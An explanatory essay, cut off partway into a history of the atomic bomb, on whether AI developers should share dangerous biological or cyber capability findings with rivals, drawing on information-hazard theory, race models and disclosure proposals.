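# Sharing dangerous-capability findings with rival AI developers

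## What a dangerous-capability finding is and what telling a rival does

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. A dangerous-capability finding is evidence that a model can substantially help with such large-scale harm or carry it out. A developer with such a finding has to decide what to do with its own model and whom to tell. Deciding whether to tell competitors is particularly difficult.

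Suppose a laboratory's tests show that an unreleased model has crossed the threshold for dangerous biological capability in its safety policy. A competitor is about six months behind. The competitor's next model will probably have the same capability, and nobody outside the competitor knows whether its staff will test for it before release. If the laboratory warns them, they may test earlier, add safeguards or hold the model back. But they will also learn from the warning that a model only somewhat better than theirs has the capability, and that the laboratory already has such a model.

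Companies may face this choice soon. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), AI executives and biosecurity experts increasingly believe that biology will be the next field after cybersecurity to need protection, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are stepping up their biological testing. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, which develops virology tests for AI models, told the newspaper that he expects an alarm over biology similar to the one that Anthropic's Mythos model caused in cybersecurity this year.

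### How a developer arrives at a finding

A threshold is a level of capability that a developer sets in advance in its safety policy. A model that reaches it must have stronger safeguards. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a threshold called "High". *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons* (Jackson, 2025) reported that a model at this level in biology could give "meaningful assistance to novice actors with basic relevant training" who want to create a biological or chemical threat.

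Nobody can directly measure how much AI helps novices build a weapon, because that would mean asking them to build one. Developers rely on indirect tests, which give conflicting results. One is the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions from the non-profit SecureBio about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Some three dozen leading experts averaged 22 per cent on portions of it, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, while recent models working alone scored between 55 and 61 per cent. Another non-profit, Active Site, published the results of a laboratory trial in February 2026. It gave 153 people with minimal experience in biology tasks relevant to producing a virus; some had help from AI models and the rest had only the internet. Four people with AI help completed the core tasks, against five without it. The trial could easily have missed a modest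 effect because so few people in either group succeeded, but it does show that a model can score well on an examination without giving novices much practical help.

The result also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools or further training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. It had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed much better when prompted to work through a problem step by step. Safety training makes elicitation harder, because a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may show little of what it could do without that training.

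A model that succeeds at a task in testing can do at least that much, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right prompt. A test therefore gives a lower bound on the model's capabilities, and *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats it as one in a formal model of such testing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise holds that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

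"Threshold crossed" can mean that testers watched the model do the dangerous thing, or that the model did well enough on substitute tasks that the developer is no longer confident it can't. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google adopted precautions in 2025 for the second reason. Hindustan Times reports that the companies could no longer rule out their models helping people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons. A competitor who hears only that a threshold was crossed cannot know which kind of finding was made, and may mistake a precaution for proof that the model has the capability.

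### Warning value

The warning value of a disclosure is the harm it prevents by leading a rival to test its model, add safeguards, delay or prepare defences. In practice, testing comes first, because a developer is unlikely to guard against an ability it has not noticed.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes how Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations found that their modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. They published the finding in 2001, which caused some outrage because mousepox is related to smallpox. The Australian government judged it safer to publish, largely because another group might make the same kind of change to a contagious virus without considering the consequences. Similarly, an AI developer six months behind a rival might build the same dangerous capability without considering the consequences.

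Telling others also lets them check the finding. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. With the journal's agreement, they kept its genetic sequence out of public databases, which limited how many laboratories could work on a countermeasure. When other laboratories did obtain the organism, their results contradicted the earlier findings on how different the toxin was and whether the antitoxins worked. Lewis and colleagues read the case as a warning against too much caution. The lesson applies well to AI, where a finding may mean only that a developer could not rule out a capability. A second team with its own model and testers could discover that the alarm was false.

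The remaining route is defence. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes an early-warning system and lists as one benefit that people working on defence would learn which capabilities they could use themselves. Rival companies can also pay for defences together. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million to a British AI Biosecurity Lab, and Google DeepMind will also work with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. But Shevlane and Dafoe argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that the benefit of disclosure depends on how many more people start working on a solution and on whether a good solution exists.

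### The feasibility signal

The feasibility signal is what a disclosure reveals about whether a capability can be reached and is worth pursuing, even when the disclosure contains no method. The usual vocabulary for it comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An information hazard, as Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined it, is a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. He distinguished several forms by what passes from one person to another:

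- In a data hazard the danger lies in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- In an idea hazard the general idea is enough, without a detailed specification. His example is the idea of using fission to make a bomb: a developer with the right preparation can figure out the rest. Merely demonstrating that a thing is possible can have the same effect.
- In an attention hazard the idea or data may already be known, and the risk comes from pointing at it. If defenders talk mainly about viral attacks, an adversary may conclude that viruses are a more promising weapon than the alternatives.

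A bare statement that a model has crossed a biological threshold contains no dangerous data, but it is an idea hazard to a rival who doubted that language models could give this sort of help. Few AI developers can still doubt this, so for most of them the attention hazard is probably larger, because the news makes biology a higher priority among the things they already knew a model might do.

Calling a finding an information hazard does not settle whether to share it. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* points out that the term refers to a risk of harm, and information that carries such a risk can still do more good than harm. Withholding a finding also does not always keep it secret. Bostrom noted that an adversary who discovers an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden idea is valuable and invest more in it. AI companies give outsiders many chances to make such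 inferences, for example when a launch is delayed without explanation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the scope of its own redactions, which lets competitors know that the company is withholding something.

How the signal compares with the warning depends heavily on lead time, which is how long after one developer's finding a rival would reach the same capability without being told. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss a related factor, counterfactual possession, which is whether a would-be attacker would have acquired the knowledge anyway. If so, publishing it changes little. There is reason to expect short lead times in AI. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that developers with the most computing power generally reach a new capability first, and that more efficient training then lets a growing number of others reproduce it. *The 2026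 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) puts models with publicly downloadable weights 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability.

A competitor that would have reached the capability in six weeks anyway gains six weeks from being told, and the warning may arrive just before it releases a model without safeguards. A competitor two years behind gains far more time and has no model to test yet. On this reasoning, a short lead favours telling. However, a competitor may already have a model with the capability and not know it. A warning is most valuable to that competitor, but it also reveals what its model can do.

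### Who ends up deciding

Several developers may make similar findings within a few months of one another, and any one of them can disclose alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when any one of several well-meaning people can take a step that affects everybody, the person who most underrates the harm tends to decide for all. They called this the unilateralist's curse.

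In the model, disclosure would do harm, so its true value *V* is negative. Each of *N* developers, none of them selfish or biased, estimates that value with a random error, and *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors. The probability that a single developer wrongly concludes that disclosure is worthwhile is *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*), and the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and *V* is −1, one developer makes the mistake about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one makes it is about 50 per cent with four developers and about 82 per cent with ten.

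Their historical example is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how it worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out how the bomb functioned and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was worsening the Cold War.

One remedy is for each party to discount its own judgement and demand a larger apparent benefit before acting. The more parties there are, the larger that benefit should be. Another remedy is for the parties to consult each other, but as Bostrom and colleagues recognised, sharing the information may itself be the act in dispute. A laboratory cannot ask a competitor whether to tell it about a finding, so it would need to consult somebody who is not building a rival model. An earlier version of the argument supports this. *The Unilateralist's Curse*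 (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) recommended deferring to institutions that restrain lone action, and cited scientific journals that had agreed to screen papers open to misuse and take outside advice on them.

The curse is easy to overapply. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, cites the original paper's concession that history does not clearly support its advice to conform. The model also assumes that everybody acts for the common good and errs independently. AI companies have commercial motives both for silence and for publicity, and their safety staff read much the same research, so their errors are probably correlated, which makes the number of companies matter less. The effect also reverses when everybody must agree before acting. If a joint warning required every company's consent, the company most afraid of the feasibility signal would block it.

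### How much to tell

Shevlane and colleagues gave the first full statement of this problem for AI. They came from the competing developers Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and from universities and research institutes. They recommended that developers share concerning test results with other developers to help them avoid training risky systems. They also described how sharing could go wrong, and listed four kinds of hazardous information: results, the datasets used for testing, elicitation techniques, and trained models. Separating the bare fact that a model crossed a threshold from the scores behind it gives five levels of detail.

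At the lowest level of disclosure, the laboratory tells its competitor only that a model has crossed a threshold. Safety policies are often public, so the competitor can look up roughly what the ability is. It also learns that a model not far beyond its own has reached that level, but not by what margin or on what kind of evidence. Even this much could be dangerous if it reached the wrong people. One concern has been that public results might spur investment in new weapons programmes or cyber-offensive efforts.

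Scores also show by what margin a model passed a threshold, and they reveal a good deal about the model as a whole, because dangerous capabilities tend to rise with general ability. The paper therefore warns that a competitor who sees the scores may realise it is falling behind and sacrifice safety to catch up. Scores shared before release also reveal that a product is coming, and the competitor may rush out its own with less testing. The worry is plausible, but the paper supports it with research on technology races and gives no instance of it happening. To limit the danger, the paper sketches a rule under which developers would tell one another only that a model had passed certain high thresholds, and share more after deployment.

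A competitor that receives the tests themselves can run them on its own model, which gives its staff something more concrete to act on than a general warning. But anyone who has a set of dangerous questions and answers can also train a model on it, which makes the model's test results unreliable and may teach it the dangerous material. Developers can choose how much of a test to share. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) grades disclosure to outside evaluators from assertions about test runs, through methods and sample sizes, up to full reports with transcripts of attempts to make the model misbehave. Because transcripts may contain hazardous material, it suggests redaction and non-disclosure agreements. These safeguards suit an evaluator with no product of its own, but a competitor can keep the material confidential and still act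 on the knowledge that the capability is achievable.

The hardest choice is whether to share elicitation methods. A competitor that has the right test questions but prompts its model poorly may find nothing and become less careful, in which case the warning has done harm. But the technique that would correct its result would also help a bad actor elicit the same capability from a similar model. Shevlane and colleagues urged particular caution about techniques that had taken creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to develop. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes nearly the same distinction between research on assessing dangerous capabilities, some of which is in everyone's interest, and methods for eliciting more of them, which could be sensitive to share.

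The last level is sharing the model and its training recipe. A competitor that receives them has the capability, so the lead time falls to zero. Shevlane and colleagues compared deliberately creating a dangerously capable model, when the work is novel enough to count as research, to experiments that give viruses new powers. As a warning, this level probably gives a competitor nothing it could not get from good tests and some help running them.

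### Whom to tell

People who argue about disclosure often have different audiences in mind. A competing company, a rival state and the general public would each use the same information differently.

A model that helps novices make pathogens is mostly a liability for a competing company, which has its own reasons to restrict that ability. The danger in telling the competitor is what Bostrom calls a competitiveness hazard, in which the competitor becomes stronger and the informant's position weaker, even though no one intends harm. Developers' written policies reflect caution about this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one policy, in the language of Google DeepMind's framework, under which the developer aims to inform government authorities when a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated risk to public safety. The developer "may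 also consider" informing other outside organisations.

A rival state might want the capability for itself. Bostrom uses the term "enemy hazard" for information that makes an enemy stronger and so increases the threat. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall and colleagues, 2025), a government might fear that joint safety work would advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the other side catch up, or expose secrets. To estimate what AI-driven cyberattacks could do to a country's networks, for example, researchers may need to know those networks in depth, and few governments would show them to an adversary. Foreign governments, for their part, may come to believe that the United States would use powerful AI to threaten their countries' survival, according to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), even while it remains deeply uncertain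 whether this is technically possible. Officials who believe this could take a safety warning from an American laboratory as news of a strategic threat.

A public announcement reaches both of these audiences and everyone else. In June 2025, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* stated that the company expected its upcoming models to reach High in biology. Every competitor and government could read that, whether or not OpenAI would have chosen to write to them. Such notices usually stay at the lowest level of detail, which limits what a capable rival gains from them, but the size of the audience also matters. Lewis and colleagues argue that an easily discovered hazard can be shared widely when the likely bad actors are few and sophisticated, since they probably know it or soon will. If the bad actors are many and unskilled, publicising even an easily rediscovered insight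 can be risky, because many of them would never have reached it alone. Writing privately to one competent competitor is much closer to the first situation than publishing a blog post is.

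## When a warning makes a race more dangerous

A rival that receives a warning learns something about its place in the race as well as about the danger. If it learns it is only slightly behind, it may skip tests it would otherwise have run. Researchers have studied this possibility mainly through game theory, which works out what competitors would do if each acted in its own interest, given what the others were likely to do. Two closely related models give different results on whether it is safer for competitors to know one another's capabilities.

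### Why knowing a rival's strength can raise the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

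A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team builds a safe AI first, its payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

An example shows how public knowledge of capabilities makes a race more dangerous. Suppose two teams know each other's capability and their enmity is 0.5. The leader's capability is 1 and the follower's is 0.75. If both took full precautions, the leader would win and the follower would get a payoff of 0.5. But the follower could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.75, which would leave nearly a three-in-four chance that its AI would work safely. That is worth more to it than 0.5, so it has a reason to make the cut. The leader can foresee this and lowers its own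 safety to stay ahead, which leads the follower to consider a deeper cut, and so on.

The process stops when the leader's safety falls to 0.5. To win from there, the follower would have to go below 0.25, and winning with safety that low is worth no more to it than letting the leader win. The leader therefore wins with a 50 per cent chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety equals the gap between the top two teams divided by their enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the gap in the example were only 0.05, the chance of disaster would be 90 per cent. If it were 0.5 or more, the leader could take full precautions.

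When teams know only their own capabilities, strong teams expect to be ahead and can be careful, while weak teams take risks. A team of capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), where *n* is the number of teams. The danger from weak teams is limited because a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too.

The race is safest when teams do not know even their own capabilities. They all choose the same level of safety, *s*, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount ε would raise a team's chance of winning by about ε/μ, and a win is worth *s* times *e* more than a loss. The cut would also add a risk of ε to any victory, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), and if μ is at least *en*, every team takes full precautions.

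Armstrong and colleagues derived the overall probability of disaster for each case. For two teams, their formulas give the following results:

| Enmity | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
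| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

Risk falls as μ rises, because teams then tend to differ so much in ability that cutting corners seldom changes who wins. But it falls more slowly when capabilities are public. A disaster becomes likely under private knowledge only if every team happens to be weak, whereas under public knowledge it becomes likely whenever the top two are close in ability, which happens more often. Sharing therefore doubles the risk in the third row, from 15 to 30 per cent. In the fourth row, where enmity is moderate and ability counts for less, sharing makes the race safer.

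Armstrong and colleagues concluded that outsiders might encourage teams to share what they know when enmity is low and capability matters little, and to keep it private otherwise. They also noted that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they would need to agree on slowing down. When capabilities are public, every additional team makes the race more dangerous, so a developer that warns five competitors at once may be in a worse position than one that warns only one.

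### What changes when luck matters

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this assumption. They kept the choice between safety and speed, this time for two states developing a dangerous military technology, but let luck influence the result. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, and *d* is a number that they call decisiveness, the first state's chance of winning is:

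P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

With a decisiveness of 0, the race is a coin toss whatever the states do. As decisiveness rises, a small lead becomes more likely to bring victory. In the limit of infinite decisiveness, the state with the higher score always wins, and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

Cutting safety benefits a state only if doing so raises its chance of winning enough to outweigh the added risk of disaster. For example, two equally capable states that both take full precautions and have an enmity of 0.9 each have an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.55. If one cuts its safety from 1 to 0.8, it gains a lead of 0.2. At a decisiveness of 1, this raises its chance of winning only to 55 per cent, and its expected payoff falls to 0.48. At a decisiveness of 20, its chance of winning rises to 98 per cent and its expected payoff to 0.79.

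Public knowledge of capabilities is dangerous because it reveals when a race is close, but states in a close race have little to gain from recklessness if luck plays a large part. Private knowledge is dangerous because a state may think it is behind and take risks to catch up. In the paper's main numerical example, with an enmity of 0.9, private knowledge is riskier than public knowledge when decisiveness is below about 6, and public knowledge is riskier above that. The race is still safest when no state knows any state's capabilities, including its own, although real competitors usually have some idea of their own.

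In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager considered two assumptions in the earlier model unrealistic. The first was that the stronger team always wins, and dropping it produces the different result about information. The second was that only the winner can cause a disaster. When they let the loser's precautions matter too, the race became more dangerous regardless of what the states knew, because each state bore less of the consequences of its own carelessness. This matters for biological and cyber capabilities because a company that comes second can still release a model without safeguards, and an attacker can use that model just as well as the leader's.

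To illustrate their results, Emery-Xu and colleagues compared two Cold War races. The Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 showed the United States that its rival was further along than it had thought. President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority for the American satellite programme, but now he did, and the first American satellite followed within four months. In the missile race, the Soviet Union made claims instead of demonstrations. Premier Nikita Khrushchev declared that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States rapidly built more missiles. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles against its own 40, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

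Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the missile build-up by credibly sharing its real capabilities. Their examples show how the mechanism might work, but they are a weak test of the model because the researchers chose them to fit it. Still, the missile case suggests that if an AI company announces a threshold without giving evidence, its rivals may imagine a larger lead than it has.

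Whether sharing is dangerous in AI therefore depends partly on how decisive the competition is, which Emery-Xu and colleagues admit is hard to quantify. They expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, since developers then know what will bring progress. This arguably describes a company that is six months behind and uses similar methods. But a company can still sell an AI system it releases a few months after a competitor's, so the prize for being first is smaller than in a race for a decisive weapon. That corresponds to lower enmity, which makes states more careful in both models.

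### News about danger and news about feasibility

The main reason to give a warning is to tell competitors that the technology is more dangerous than they thought. In both models, all the competitors already know exactly how much risk they add by cutting corners, so the models cover only what a warning reveals about who is ahead. The models also fix in advance what everyone knows, and Emery-Xu and colleagues left voluntary disclosure to future work.

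Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) came closer to covering both kinds of news in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They modelled two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant work. They assumed, based on surveys of AI researchers, that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Two other quantities in the model resemble the two effects of a warning. One is how much harm states expect if they lose control of the technology, and greater expected harm favours pausing. The other is how certain they are that they can build it at all. Greater certainty encourages racing, because the leader becomes more confident of victory and the state behind it more desperate.

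A dangerous-capability finding could raise a rival state's estimates of both how harmful the technology may be and how likely it is to work. The preprint does not show which effect would be larger. It also assumes that losing control hurts both sides equally. A government might instead believe that it could use a biological or cyber capability against its enemies while protecting itself. If so, a warning could make the capability more attractive.

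In the same model, the leader can pause because it fears a catastrophe while the state behind it races because it now has a chance to overtake. A developer could create that situation by telling a competitor that it has found a dangerous capability and is holding its model back, since this would give the competitor a reason for caution but also reveal a chance to take the lead.

An older model, in Song and Zhao's *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2018), isolates the effect of learning that a project is feasible. Two firms work on a project whose first stage may be impossible, and each can keep a success secret. The longer they work without success, the less they believe in the project. Suppose both firms start out 50 per cent confident that the first stage is possible, and both disclose any success at once. If neither has succeeded by the average time one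 firm would need to complete a possible first stage, their confidence has fallen to about 12 per cent. An announcement from either firm immediately raises it to 100 per cent.

The firms in this model announce an early success to claim the reward. If success comes later, they keep it secret and hope the other firm will give up. A disclosure therefore does the most to revive a competitor that was close to quitting. Any firm that announces a success in the model also hands over the solution, so the model overstates what a bare warning gives away. AI developers are also unlikely to be close to abandoning the technology. A better example of a competitor close to quitting is a state that has looked into using language models for weapons work and decided they are not good enough.

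### Competitors that can watch each other

The race models discussed so far treat the competition as a single decision. Real developers can observe one another over several years and adjust, which may make openness safer. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of frontier AI to let safety research catch up. Later that month, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examined when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to.

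In the model, each firm continuously chooses how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Knowledge about safety advances at a constant rate, slower than the firms' full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Racing makes profits grow faster but increases this risk. Suppose that two equal firms' profits would grow by 20 per cent a year if both raced, and that safety advances half as fast as the firms can. Keeping pace with safety is more profitable for both firms than racing once the risk of disaster from racing is equivalent to more than about 10 per cent a year.

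A warning that persuades a rival that this risk is higher than it thought makes the rival more inclined to slow down. A developer that discloses a threshold finding before launch also gives competitors an earlier view of its internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh considered what happens when a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys its model. The longer the progress stays hidden, the larger the lead a firm can build before its competitor responds, which makes cheating more tempting and restraint harder to sustain. This conflicts with the result in *Racing to the Precipice*, because firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to what they see instead of choosing their precautions once.

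A single warning still provides much less than mutual visibility, because the sender learns nothing about the recipient, which can go on working in secret. The model also omits an important danger. It counts only the risk from the more advanced firm's capability, so when the firms are pacing themselves, one that is behind does no harm by developing at full speed until it catches up. But if a dangerous capability lies below the frontier, a firm that is catching up can do harm by releasing it without safeguards. An attack carried out with one company's AI model also would not necessarily destroy both companies' profits, so they may have less reason for restraint than in the model.

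There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more right away, but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round.

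The hypotheses the researchers registered in advance failed. Players chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the decisions of 338 participants. The clearest was that people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had just done so. The evidence about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. Players who were further ahead after two safe choices tended to play more safely, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

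The setback in this game hurt only the player who took the risk, and both players could always see the state of the race, so the experiment did not test disclosure. It does suggest that what a competitor learns from a warning about the sender's behaviour could matter as much as what it learns about the sender's lead. If the warning describes the safeguards the sender has adopted along with the capability, the competitor also learns that the sender made a safe choice.

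### Close and distant rivals: an illustration

The considerations so far pull in different directions, and a simple calculation helps to show when each one dominates. It is an illustration with invented figures and comes from none of the published models. The net benefit of a warning is:

net benefit = *q*·*m* − *a*·*h*

Here *q* is the chance that the warning makes the rival add safeguards before using the capability, and *m* is the number of months of unsafeguarded use that this prevents. The harm the warning causes depends on *a*, how many months earlier the rival reaches the capability, and *h*, the harm of one month in which the rival merely has it. All harm, caused or prevented, is measured relative to the harm of one month of unsafeguarded use, so an *h* of 0.5 means that a month of possession is half as harmful.

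| | *q* | *m* | *a* | *h* | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close rival | 0.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +2.75 |
| Distant rival | 0.2 | 6 | 12 | 0.5 | −4.8 |

The close rival's model is nearly ready, so the rival has a good chance of acting on the warning and saves only two weeks of development. The expected benefit is 3 and the expected harm is 0.25. The distant rival has nothing to test yet and is less likely to add safeguards because of the warning, but it saves a year of development. The expected benefit is 1.2 and the expected harm is 6.

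The net benefit is zero at the break-even point, *a* = *qm*/*h*. With the close rival's other figures, the warning does more good than harm if it speeds the rival up by less than six months. A warning cannot speed a rival up by more than the rival's lag, so on these figures it is always worth warning a rival that is less than six months behind. The 2026 Singapore Consensus puts openly downloadable models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, a range that extends both below and above six months. For the distant rival, the break-even point is 2.4 months.

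Warning the close rival would be worthwhile if there were only about a 4 per cent chance that it would add safeguards, whereas warning the distant rival would only break even, even if the warning were certain to work. The harm of possession matters more for the distant rival. Warning it would also break even if *h* were 0.1, meaning that a month of possession was a tenth as harmful as a month of unsafeguarded use. That might be realistic for a company that keeps its model on secure servers and does not want to use the capability. For a state with a weapons programme, *h* could be 1 or higher, because possession would quickly lead to use.

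The formula leaves out the risk central to the race models, that a warning may make the rival more reckless. We can account for this by subtracting the probability that it happens multiplied by the extra months of unsafeguarded use it would cause. If recklessness would add six months, the benefit of warning the close rival disappears when that probability reaches about 46 per cent. In the earlier models, a warning is most likely to make a rival more reckless when the two developers are hostile, nearly level and confident that a little more speed would decide the race.

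Other omissions are harder to quantify. A false alarm brings no benefit from safeguards, but it may still prompt the rival to look for the capability. The warning may leak to people who would never have thought of the idea. The formula weights every month equally, although a single attack could do more harm than many months of ordinary misuse. It also treats *q* and *a* as independent, when a more detailed disclosure would probably raise both.

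The distant rival's hostility also enters the formula only through *h*. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes a model of states deciding whether to deploy a technology before they know how to reduce its risks. In the model, a lagging state that is only moderately adversarial or not very capable uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. A disclosure that helps such a state catch up therefore removes the main thing keeping it from deploying the technology. *The IAEA Solution* models a possible bargain in which the lagging state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. A leader that could arrange this would give the lagging state a reason for restraint along with the warning.

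Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI tried to estimate something close to *a*. According to the model's system card, a safety document published with it, OpenAI asked expert forecasters how the timing and publicity of the launch might affect the pace of AI development elsewhere. The forecasters expected a further six-month delay and quieter publicity to reduce the acceleration. OpenAI described its method as experimental. A commercial launch also differs from a warning because it shows competitors how much customers want the product.

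### Why sharing may still reduce the risk

The illustration covers only the rival's actions, but a warning can also help people build defences. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework weighs this benefit against how much disclosure helps attackers. Besides counterfactual possession and the effort that goes into a solution, its factors include whether attackers can apply the knowledge and how easily a solution would spread. Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders, since a company can write a patch and send it to its users. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against assuming that the same holds for AI research. A cyber finding may lead to fixes within weeks, whereas a biological finding may point to a weakness that no vaccine addresses, so the case for telling many people is usually stronger in cybersecurity.

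There is also a broader argument that sharing information about AI capabilities lowers risk even if it attracts more investment, partly because developers are less likely to be surprised by what their models can do. A developer that underestimates its models will probably protect them poorly, because it chooses security measures based on how much harm it thinks a stolen model could do. Even a cautious developer can fail if, for example, it wrongly assumes that a model cannot tell a test from real use. Governments are also more likely to act when they have clear evidence of a dangerous capability.

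On this view, the harm from faster development is smaller than it first appears. The companies pushing hardest already know a great deal about what their models can do, and shortages of chips and skilled staff limit how much faster they can go. New information does more to change the minds of people outside those companies, including officials who could regulate them. Some of the acceleration may also be temporary, because early investment uses up easy improvements that would otherwise have come later. Suppose speeding up progress by one day now slows it by half a day in the future. The exchange is good if a day is worth more than twice as much then, when researchers can study more dangerous systems and governments are paying closer attention.

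The claim that the acceleration is temporary is the least secure part of the argument. Early success could instead attract money and talent that speed up every later stage, and it is hard to predict which effect will be larger. The claim also applies poorly to a specific dangerous capability. A rival that learns to use a model for cyberattacks a month early has an extra month to attack, and slower progress afterwards does not undo the damage.

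If the news mainly changes the minds of people who knew little about AI, sharing it can also add to the danger, because some of them may be officials in a hostile state who had not considered AI for weapons. The case for sharing is stronger for general information about what AI systems can do, where the main risk is that society fails to prepare, than for a finding about a particular route to mass harm. It also depends on whether others would soon have tried the same thing. Testing a model for something that thousands of users are about to try reveals little, but testing it for something nobody had thought of may reveal the idea.

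Companies might also treat results on dangerous tasks as a ranking and compete to have the most capable model. To prevent this, an outside evaluator could publish, without naming the models, only the best result on each task or the number of models that completed it. The public would still learn what AI could do, and no company would gain a score to advertise. This would not work when a company warns a competitor directly, since the competitor would know whose model the warning was about.

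## How weapons programmes learned that a weapon was possible

After the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, many people argued that the most valuable secret of the atomic bomb had been that it could be made. If they were right, merely warning a rival that a dangerous capability exists gives it most of what it needs. The bomb's history only partly supports this argument, because "possible" meant different things at different times.

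In 1939, newspaper readers could learn that a uranium bomb might be possible in principle. Wellerstein (2014) points out in *Death dust, 1941* that by the early 1940s atomic bombs were a staple of science journalism and science fiction. Far fewer people knew that a country could build one within a few years, and nobody knew for certain that one would work until the summer of 1945. Each piece of news reached different governments at different times, so we can compare how they responded.

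### The attempt to keep fission quiet

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and feared from the start that it could lead to a bomb. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Weart used the physicists' letters and later interviews to reconstruct what happened next. Leading British physicists thought the reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the versions Szilard had in mind at the time.

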